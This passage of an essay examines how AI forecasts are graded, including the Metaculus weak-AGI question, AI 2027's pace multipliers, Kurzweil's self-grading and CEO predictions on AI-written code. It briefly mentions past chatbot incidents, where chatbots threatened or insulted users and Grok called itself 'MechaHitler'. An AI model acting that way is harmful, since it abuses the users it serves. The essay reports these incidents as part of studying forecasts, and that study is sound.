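The wording of one forecast also changed. In January she asked for a win rate at Slay the Spire 2 "comparable to a top player". The August post adds that the player has had 50 hours of practice, which is an easier standard. AI met neither version, and the addition may only spell out what she had meant. Readers can see the change because the January post is still online.

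She also forecast that the longest METR time horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 14.5 hours in February, according to akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*, and by early March she thought her forecast was too low. The top of her range was too long for METR to measure accurately, so if progress is that fast, nobody will be able to say how far off her median was.

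### A definition that outlived its purpose

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened a question on Metaculus that about 1,800 people have since answered. A single system has to do four things:

- hold its own in a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person;
- solve Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to interpret;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
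- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 of its rooms within 100 hours of play.

Each item stood for an ability that AI lacked in 2020. Together they were supposed to show that one system could handle very different tasks.

The Decoder reported in 2023 that the median forecast date was January 2026, compared with October 2042 a year earlier and 2050 in early 2020. January 2026 passed without a resolution, and the question is still open. The median was 23 June 2028 at one point in 2026, and the latest figure from Metaculus, from the second half of that year, is 3 September 2027.

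By then, many people thought that AI had already met the intent of the question. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four items as met in February 2026, all but the Atari game. But he credited GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4 with one item each, and the criteria require a single system to meet all four. On the game, *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes tests of OpenAI's agent Operator and concludes that it met the original intention, although it struggled with the exact challenge.

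The remaining obstacles have little to do with generality. AI companies gain almost nothing from running this game under these conditions. The criteria also require fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data. That was a sensible precaution in 2020, but training data drawn from much of the public web almost certainly includes more. In a Turing test, a judge can often expose a chatbot by asking for something its maker forbids. The 2027 date therefore partly reflects whether forecasters expect anyone to stage and document the demonstration.

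In the copy of the rules kept by Our World in Data (2023), Anthony and two AI experts of his choice settle disputes by majority vote. The resolution date is then the day somebody first described the successful system in public. The panel could rule in 2027 that a model from 2025 had qualified, and everyone who had forecast a later date would lose points.

Some claims are worded too loosely to be marked right or wrong. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether its new model met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anthony's question, by contrast, will have an answer, though few people may still want to know it.

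### Easy to decide, or worth deciding

Cotra's most important forecast for 2026 is close to impossible to grade, because no company will run the experiment that would settle it. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would become almost fully automated, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. By August she preferred a different threshold, the point at which a company would be better off losing its human technical staff than its AI agents, but no company will test that either.

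Small everyday tasks can also be hard to define precisely. The 2025 forecasting contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten included a question about an AI placing a Starbucks order, but the organisers annulled it.

SWE-bench Verified has the reverse problem. A computer can score it by running tests on the repaired software, but a reader's comment on a post by the AI Futures Project cites a METR finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed. According to the same comment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes under automatic grading to about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the work. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the benchmark score perfectly and still been badly wrong about how much usable work it represented.

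Organisers can ask what share of a model's repairs will pass the tests and also what share of a random sample of 100 the maintainers would accept. The first question costs almost nothing to settle. The second requires paying maintainers and telling them in advance what counts as acceptable. A sample of 100 would leave an uncertainty of about ten percentage points either way, which is small enough to detect a gap as large as the one METR found.

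## Scenarios graded by their authors and by outsiders: AI 2027 and its forerunners

A survey organiser can settle the wording of a question before anyone answers it, but a book about the future is written as prose, which somebody, often the author, has to divide into separate claims years later.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for arguing that information technology improves exponentially, described life in 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Once the date had passed, Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, marked 115 of 147 predictions "entirely correct" and another 12 "essentially correct". Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, doubted this and asked volunteers to grade the same book. A second group did so on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earn points. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, reported much lower marks:

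| Grader | Claims counted | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |

### Where the grades parted

The graders did not agree on how many predictions there were. Kurzweil had earlier counted 108, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. The count matters because related predictions tend to fail together. If a book predicts a device and three uses for it, and the device never appears, a grader can record one miss or four.

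Most of the gap probably comes from how the graders read ordinary words. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counted cameras and music players as portable computers.

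In *Assessing Kurzweil*, volunteers had to judge each prediction by what a reader in 1999 would have understood, giving ambiguous claims no benefit of the doubt. The test was whether someone who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

Lateness explains little of the difference between Kurzweil's grades and those in Armstrong's assessment. Kurzweil's 12 "essentially correct" predictions were ones he expected to come true within a few years, but Armstrong also allowed two extra years, up to 2011.

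The volunteers' marks have their own weaknesses. Only nine of the 18 people who offered to help Armstrong did any grading. They assessed between 10 and 172 claims each, but giving every volunteer equal weight hardly changed the result. Some may not have known that an obscure technology was already on sale. They also gave full marks for trivial claims. One volunteer marked Kurzweil's claim "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" false but gave him full credit for the next sentence, that local roads were still mostly conventional.

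Armstrong thought even 30% was far better than chance, but nobody can calculate a chance rate for claims like these. A fair baseline would be another person's predictions from 1999, split up and graded the same way.

### Turning a scenario into a pace

Numerical predictions leave less room to argue over wording, and *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) includes many of them in a story that runs from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding, uses AI to speed up its own research, and reaches superintelligence within a year. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, helped him get the job. Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that a reader could mistake the 2021 scenario for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. Alexander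 co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not an independent judge. Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that AI propaganda was less effective than he had feared in 2021.

AI 2027 describes a single path without probabilities, so a grader cannot calculate a Brier score. It also did not forecast that superintelligence would probably arrive in 2027. The authors explained in a November 2025 note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030.

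The authors therefore graded speed. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, gives each measure a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The published figures for OpenAI's valuation show how this works:

1. The clock starts in April 2025, when the scenario appeared and OpenAI was worth $300 billion.
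2. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months later.
3. OpenAI was actually worth $500 billion in October 2025, about six months after the start.
4. Dividing 2.5 by 6 gives 0.42, so the valuation grew at about 42% of the scenario's pace.

In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland gives the group's own figure as 44%. A small difference is expected because the scenario gives only a month, not a day. Counting to 1 June would give 32%, and counting to 30 June would give 48%. Lifland also says that valuation and revenue average 80%, so revenue was growing at about 116% of the scenario's pace.

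### Which average?

The authors graded 15 numerical predictions, and their main result was that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They averaged within each category and then across categories, which gives 58% to 66% depending on the method. Without grouping by category, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. Computing power gets almost half the weight in a direct average but counts as only one category in an average of categories. The authors prefer the second method because they are mainly uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and capabilities can be tracked directly.

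The choice has large consequences for the forecast. The scenario's "takeoff", from full coding automation to superintelligence, takes up 2027, which is months 21 to 33 after publication. Dividing both numbers by the pace gives new dates:

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
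| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The 65% row matches the authors' published takeoff dates, late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Their reason for averaging by category is good, and the method makes their predictions look worse. But they gave that reason after seeing the outcomes. If the scenario had come with a list of categories and weights, nobody would have to trust their judgement about which average to prefer.

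### What an audit must catch

The grade for AI 2027's prediction of METR's time horizon depends on which curve is used. At an 80% success rate, the measured time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the model behind AI 2027. But the graph its authors had shared with the public contained an error, and its curve rose faster. Measured growth was 0.66 times the pace of that curve. An auditor should grade the published curve, because that is the forecast readers saw, and report the grade for the corrected curve beside it. The authors disclosed both figures.

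Another low grade was for "uplift", the extent to which AI speeds up AI companies' own software research, which was running at only 17% of the predicted pace. The grade was low because Kokotajlo and Lifland had changed the starting point. After the scenario appeared, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, and the two concluded that uplift in early 2025 had been lower than they thought.

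A hypothetical example shows how this affects the grade. Suppose the authors estimated uplift at 15% in April 2025 and predicted 35% by December. They later decide that it was zero in April and 18% in December. By the revised estimates, uplift grew by 18 points, close to the 20 they predicted. Measured from the original April estimate, it grew by only three points, which is 15% of the predicted pace.

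Kokotajlo says something similar happened here, with the slope about what they expected but the whole line lower. This makes the 17% easy to misread. Second Thoughts at first reported that uplift itself was 17% of the prediction. Lifland corrected this, but wrote that the pace was "17% slower", which would be a multiplier of 0.83. Nobody can observe uplift directly, so both the original and the revised figures are the scenario authors' estimates.

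The starting value may also have distorted the grade for SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark. AI 2027 predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The grading uses 74.5% as the best actual score, so the gain was 19% of the prediction. But when the scenario appeared, the best models scored about 62% to 65% with a single attempt at each problem and only about 70% with repeated attempts. The 72% therefore looks like a repeated-attempt score, while the 74.5% came from single attempts. Starting from 65%, the gain was 48% of the prediction. With repeated attempts at both ends, the gain from 72% to Claude Sonnet 4's 80.2% was 63% of the prediction.

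AI 2027's authors also judged the scenario's qualitative claims and found most of them on pace. These verdicts ("seems correct", "fairly accurate") raise the same problem as Kurzweil's grading of his own predictions, though these authors are harder on themselves. They admit that one passage described what was already true in April 2025. They also flag a possible miss. The scenario said that extreme incidents like those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users unprompted, would stop, but in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke, and the authors could not decide whether that exclusion covered the Grok incident.

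### Outsiders' grades

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review from about six months after the scenario's publication, concluded that its predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. The reviewer described progress as one month behind. That is five months' progress in six, or about 83% of the scenario's pace, which is the figure to compare with "65% of the pace".

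Another reader has followed 53 of the scenario's predictions for about a year on a public website, where each has its own page of evidence. In spring 2026 the tally was:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker's headline figure is that 27 of 53 predictions (51%) are confirmed, ahead or on track. Excluding the nine that nobody can test yet raises the share to 61%, and also excluding those rated "emerging" raises it to 87%. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 26%. An "on track" rating is itself a forecast that the prediction will come true, so later events can overturn it.

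The tracker's owner noticed that predictions about security and risk tended to come true earlier than predictions about capabilities. In the scenario, an AI with exceptional hacking skills appears in early 2027, but about a year before then Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown software flaws. A single average pace does not show this difference. The tracker is not fully independent of the scenario's authors, because its owner uses their grades to calibrate his own.

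In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised their own estimate to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the increase was real, since valuations had caught up with the scenario by the spring. But they also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the missed SWE-bench prediction, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. This makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it means the new figure is not comparable with February's 65%.

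*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* names public concern about AI as the largest miss. The authors wonder whether they should have chosen a different measure, because AI seems much more prominent to them than it was a year earlier, even though the survey they picked shows no change. They rightly kept the miss in the record. The scenario's mid-2026 chapter also had China's government consolidating the country's AI projects, and they see no sign of that.

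### Two scorecards for Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters and an AI race between the United States and China. Readers have graded it in at least two scorecards, and both relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude to collect the evidence.

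The first, from March 2026, listed revenue as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had expected AI revenue to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but the best available figure was $60 billion. A commenter objected that this was not a bad miss with three months still to go, and the organiser softened the wording. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. Whether the prediction was correct depends on whose revenue Aschenbrenner meant.

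The second scorecard, from mid-2026, grades eight claims: three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as wrong. The wrong one is that freely downloadable models would fade and leave the United States with a lasting lead. The grader put the best Chinese open models only three to six months behind the leading proprietary ones. The grader read the claim as a careful reader of the essay would have in 2024, much as Armstrong had told his volunteers to do. On a narrower reading, the claim still holds, because the very best models remain proprietary.

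This scorecard also specifies what would change each verdict. The claim about open models would go back to "open" if the gap widened beyond about 18 months for two consecutive model generations. Readers can therefore check whether the grader follows these rules when new evidence arrives, which they could not do with Kurzweil's grades.

### From the record to a new forecast

The AI Futures Project built AI 2027 partly so that its authors could measure their error and correct their forecasts. Their dated updates include forecasts for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for this was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median to mid-2028, and the August update moved it to November 2027. In August, Lifland's median was January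 2030, and their colleague Brendan Halstead's was January 2029.

In August, Kokotajlo said AI 2027's record had led him to move his forecast one month earlier. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. Three other methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, had already given him similar dates.

The much larger change on 10 November came from new evidence. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts reality five months ahead of AI 2027. Nine months earlier, the authors had graded a closely related measure, uplift, at 17% of the scenario's pace.

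Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At 1.3 times, the same 80% share would mean AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

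The authors handled the surprise by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human ones without AI, is February 2027. This method is fragile because it relies on the rarest runs of a model that they think went wrong somewhere. Simpler extrapolations of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

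All of the update's authors now expect that milestone in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, gave even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, a condition that could prevent anyone from grading them. The August update acknowledges that the group had been unclear about this. Some authors had ignored slowdowns, while their published notes implied that they had allowed for them. In the November update, the authors call for an industry-wide pause. If they get one, a grader will have to void the forecast, unless the authors also publish their probability for the milestone with slowdowns included.

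## Statements by AI company leaders and the scorecards that grade them

Before Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's book, he and Kaj Sotala ran what was probably the first audit of many people's AI predictions. Their 2012 paper drew on a collection of 257 statements going back to Alan Turing in 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Few speakers had given probabilities, so they reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. More than a third of the years were 15 to 25 years after the statement. The predicted dates were similar for experts and non-experts, and for predictions whose dates had passed and those whose dates had not.

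Leaders of AI companies now often name dates only months or a few years ahead, so graders can check their forecasts much sooner. But the leaders still make these forecasts in interviews and blog posts, without wording them for grading.

### Four forecasts and what became of them

Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, made one of the boldest predictions in April 2024, in an online interview with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, quotes his guess that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". HeraldLIVE (2024) quotes a looser version from the same interview, "probably next year, within two years", which would allow until April 2026. The Irish Times (2024) reports that his prediction depended on electricity and hardware supplies keeping up with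 demand.

No such AI existed at the end of 2025 on any ordinary reading of Musk's forecast. In January 2026, Cotra was still forecasting when AI would play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. A grader who looked only at mathematics could argue that the forecast came true about eight months late, with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

Musk also expected AI to surpass all humans combined, "probably" within five years. Late in 2024 he gave that claim a probability of "100%", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. More recently he told the editor of The Economist that it was about five years away, so his predicted date has moved later.

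Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hedged more. In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" during 2025 and materially change what companies produce. The words "may" and "first" make the prediction about agents joining the workforce almost impossible to disprove, since one useful agent at one company would fulfil it. The claim about companies' output is harder to meet. OpenAI's own staff are a favourable test case, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. The large change for OpenAI's research staff therefore came mostly in 2026, a year later than Altman had suggested.

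OpenAI's goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026 may not have been a forecast. In October 2025, Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have one by then, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, and he also wrote that it might totally fail. But The Information called the same announcement a "very specific prediction". A company can reasonably set a goal that it has a 30% chance of reaching, so missing a goal doesn't make anyone a bad forecaster.

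In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines the intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. Altman's original goal also called for the intern to run on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which the definition leaves out.

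OpenAI's clearest figure on supervision covers tasks of four to eight hours, much shorter than "a few days". People intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of that length. OpenAI acknowledges that agents still need a lot of steering, so the dispute is mostly about how much help an intern is allowed to have.

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, called it "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", and wanted people to stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023.

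Hinton's forecast was about skill, so hospitals' continued employment of radiologists doesn't settle it. Software could become better than radiologists at reading scans while hospitals kept hiring them, because the job includes other work and cheaper scans might lead doctors to order more. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong, at least on the timescale he gave. Grading the forecast requires evidence about skill, such as a comparison of software and radiologists on the same scans in 2021.

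### Three ways to mark one forecast

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a numerical threshold in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. The transcript, Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), also includes a confidence of "maybe 70 or 80 percent", but he gave it for the broader claim that within about two to four years models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any work that people do on a computer.

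Amodei did not specify whose code he meant or how to count it. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, adopted a favourable reading in its post *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, counting only Anthropic's code. It measured the lines that staff merge into a shared code base and estimated that AI was writing about 50% of them in October 2025, a month after the six-month deadline.

Later figures are higher but differ slightly. In mid-January 2026, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code for its own new versions. Two weeks later, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide share was 70% to 90%. Another Fortune article (2026) that month gave a share of 20% to 40% for most other businesses.

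Three scoring rules give different verdicts on the same forecast:

| Rule | Anthropic's merged code | Software at most other businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no at the six-month deadline | No | No |
| Share of code reached, divided by 90% | 56% (October 2025) | 22% to 44% (January 2026) |
| Delay after the deadline | At least four months | Not there after four months |

Amodei gets no credit under the yes/no rule, but that result depends on what counts as code. Redwood thinks AI's share of Anthropic's code was probably closer to 90% than 50% if one-off scripts count. Some teams had also reached 90% for merged code by October.

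The share rule gives him more than half marks, partly because it counts code that AI was already writing when he spoke. If the share at Anthropic was 20% in March 2025, he forecast a gain of 70 points and the actual gain was 30, or 43% of the forecast gain. If the share was already 40%, the actual gain was 10 points out of a forecast 50, or 20%. People were also still writing half of the code, five times the tenth he had forecast.

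The delay rule gives him the best grade if his forecast is taken to be about Anthropic's code. The midpoint of "three to six months" is four and a half months. If Anthropic reached 90% in January 2026, it took ten months, so progress was a little less than half as fast as he had forecast. Redwood had expected 9 to 15 months. For software in general, the rule cannot give a final grade until the share reaches 90%.

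Amodei himself used the most generous interpretation of his forecast. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed this to "many teams" when Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code. Redwood criticises him more for not clearly correcting his first answer than for the forecast.

Daring Fireball's blog post *Claim Chowder* (2026) was gentler. It returned to Amodei's forecast after exactly a year, expecting to laugh at it, and concluded that he was wrong only because his remarks were too simple. Fortune's article on other businesses gave the forecast as "six to nine months" and "up to 90%". Under that wording, he would have had until December 2025, and the verdict for Anthropic would have been close to a Yes. A grader should therefore work from the transcript and keep a copy of it.

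### Scoring a sentence without a probability

Amodei gave no probability for his forecast, so a grader has to assign one before calculating a Brier score. Redwood took four and a half months as his median and estimated that he thought the forecast had about a 65% chance of coming true within six months, which yields a score of 0.42. Another grader might read "I think we'll be there" as 55%, for a score of 0.30, or as 90%, for 0.81.

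Inventing a number for a speaker also removes the incentive to report honest probabilities that a proper scoring rule creates, because that incentive works only if forecasters choose the number themselves and know how it will be scored. If the grader supplies the number afterwards, the speaker does best by being vague. Altman's "may", for example, fits a probability of 5% as well as one of 95%.

A grader can still score the statement under every reasonable reading and report only the conclusions that hold for all of them. If Amodei thought his forecast was more likely than not to come true, and the code it refers to is Anthropic's merged code, he scored worse on this question than the 0.25 he would have received for saying 50%.

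Graders can also compare the speaker with someone who disagreed at the time. The Redwood post's author, who had predicted that the forecast would fail, estimates that he would have won slightly more than one "bit" of credit from Amodei. A rival wins one bit by giving twice as much probability to what happened. For example, if Amodei's words implied a 35% chance of failure, a rival who said 70% would win one bit. The rival's probability needs the same checks as the speaker's, and in this case it is also the author's later guess about what he would have said.

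With enough statements, a grader can assign a probability to a person's phrase, as the Canadian intelligence agency did with "very unlikely". If a company leader has made 20 dated forecasts that begin "I think we'll", and eight came true on time, listeners can give the next one roughly a 40% chance. This works only if somebody collects the forecasts without regard to how they turned out and the speaker keeps using the phrase in the same way.

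Even if a speaker gave no probability, a grader can measure how late the predicted event was by dividing the time it took by the time the speaker predicted. This ratio is about 2.2 for Amodei's forecast on the Anthropic reading. Musk's forecast allowed about 21 months, and 32 months have passed, so if the event still has not happened, his ratio is at least 1.5 and rising. Graders have to record such unresolved forecasts as minimums, because leaving them out would favour the forecasters who were most wrong.

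### Two public scorecards

The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. Each is supposed to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The next year's report marks each prediction as a hit, partial or miss and gives a short reason. Benaich's team does not edit the wording after publication. The team grades its own predictions and does not assign probabilities to them.

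The headline result depends heavily on what a partial is worth:

| Report years | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | Partials count half | Partials count fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% | 66% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The 2025 predictions were the worst of the eight years if only hits count, and slightly better than average if partial hits count fully. The scorecard reports both the hits-only and half-credit figures, with a warning to treat partial hits with suspicion.

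One of those predictions graded as partial should probably have stayed open. State of AI Report had predicted that opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 US elections. It graded the prediction in October, when data centres had become a campaign issue but before the November elections. It also included the prediction in *The Calls We Got Right*.

Another entry there counts Anthropic's $450 million funding round in 2023 as proof that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI alignment organisations", groups that work on making AI systems do what people intend. Anthropic does such research but also builds and sells AI models. Readers can challenge both verdicts because the reasons for them are published.

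The authors say that most of their misses were about timing. In 2023, for example, they predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They marked this as a miss, though spending later passed that level. They defend the strict deadline by arguing that a prediction must be able to miss its date to count as a forecast.

They also reject a coin flip as the benchmark because many of their predictions are about unusual events. That makes 48% more impressive than it sounds, but nobody can tell by how much without a baseline. Readers can now vote on the nine predictions for 2027, and archiving those votes before the outcomes are known could provide a baseline.

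The AI Forecast Ledger grades other people's forecasts, choosing what it calls the loudest public predictions. Each entry has a written test, dated evidence and an archived copy of most sources. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check verdicts blind. On 4 September 2026 the site listed 11 forecasts, five of them settled. The only hit was the forecast that an AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Hinton's forecast, Amodei's 90% forecast, Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human, and Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce.

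The site does not name its operator, so readers cannot tell whether the person who chooses the claims and writes the tests has a stake in the results. The blind checks do not remove that problem, because the models only check the evidence against a test that someone else wrote. Grok is also an awkward choice for a ledger that includes Musk, because his company makes Grok.

The AI Forecast Ledger has also dropped a forecast. It listed 12 in mid-August, including an unsettled one called "Agents earn revenue", which was gone by September. The removal did not affect the score of one in five, but any list that an operator can shorten needs a permanent record of what was on it. The site's dated history for each entry is a good start. It shows that the operator added Hinton's forecast in June 2026, five years after the deadline, when it was well known that hospitals were still short of radiologists.

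The site credits its one hit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had a bet on the olympiad with another researcher, Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had put the chance of gold at 16% or more, and Christiano had put it at about 8%. Yudkowsky's Brier score is at most 0.71 and Christiano's is about 0.85, where lower is better, so Yudkowsky did deserve to win the bet. But he never forecast that an AI would probably win gold, and a scorecard that records only "hit" and leaves out his probability makes it look as if he had.

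### One in five on time, or only slightly too optimistic?

In his October 2026 review, Todd judges company leaders much more favorably. He compares four groups over about 18 months and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, while experts came somewhat closer. Company leaders were mostly the only group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have predicted well.

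This is compatible with the AI Forecast Ledger's hit rate of one in five. Suppose leaders make five forecasts, all due in six months, and the events happen after 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 months. The Ledger's rule counts one hit and four misses, while under Todd's rule all five fall within the expected range.

They also grade different forecasts. Only three of the Ledger's five settled claims come from company leaders, and those were included for their prominence, which favours extreme claims. With only five claims, a group whose forecasts came true on time half the time would still get one or none right about 19% of the time.

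Todd's comparison between groups also covers forecasts that were too slow, which neither public scorecard measures. AI passed the LEAP experts' 2030 forecast for FrontierMath about a year after they answered. They were therefore out by a factor of about five, while Amodei was out by a factor of about two on the favourable reading. FrontierMath was one of the panel's worst misses, so this pair exaggerates the difference, but a scorecard made up only of bold claims that failed would not reveal it. Todd also notes that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

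Todd's rule is slow to count a forecast as wrong. If every deadline can stretch to three times its length, Hinton's five-year forecast can't be counted as wrong until 2031, and Musk's can't until mid-2029. Amodei allows himself even more room. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin may be fair for a view of the next decade, but it is too wide to test a forecast of three to six months.

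Todd also chose his range after seeing the outcomes, so it describes the past 18 months and still needs testing on new forecasts. Readers can test it by writing down each leader's next dated claim, recording the six-to-18-month range beside it now, and later counting how many fall outside.

### What speakers and graders stand to gain

Leaders of AI companies often make forecasts in front of the people whose money they need. Musk's interviewer ran a fund that was one of Tesla's largest shareholders, according to BusinessLIVE's *Musk predicts AI will overtake smartest humans in 2025* (2024). OpenAI announced its 2026 goal for an AI research intern alongside plans for $1.4 trillion of computing power, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). An investor who thinks an automated researcher is 18 months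 away will probably pay more for a share of the company than one who thinks it is ten years away.

On Todd's evidence, company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of groups with hardly any motive to exaggerate, so a strong motive does not show that a forecast is wrong. Leaders see unreleased models and know what they are about to spend. They can also help make their forecasts come true. Redwood suggests that Anthropic's staff use AI as much as they can, partly to learn how and to test the company's own products, which raises the share of AI-written code without necessarily making anyone more productive. It guesses that engineers who have AI write 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive. A leader's forecast about the company's own operations is therefore partly a plan, and is weaker evidence about the rest of the economy.

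Redwood points out that Anthropic gains from appearing to have been right about fast progress, but that its approach to AI risk depends on people trusting what it tells them. A leader who cares about that trust should want a checkable record. Redwood's post asks Anthropic to publish the share of its code that AI writes in an official document and explain how it measured that share, because off-the-cuff remarks have proved unreliable.

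Graders also have motives that could bias their verdicts. Critics accused Todd of believing executives' hype in 2025, so a finding that the executives were nearly right also defends his earlier article, though he grades his own forecasts as too slow. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and benefits from each one it marks "partial". The AI Forecast Ledger provides ready-written posts for sharing its verdicts, and a famous person's failure probably attracts more readers than a modest success. The website Boys Who Cried AI has no place for forecasts that came true, because it is built around "Why incorrect" notes. One of these appears under the mathematician Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction that superhuman intelligence would be possible within 30 years.

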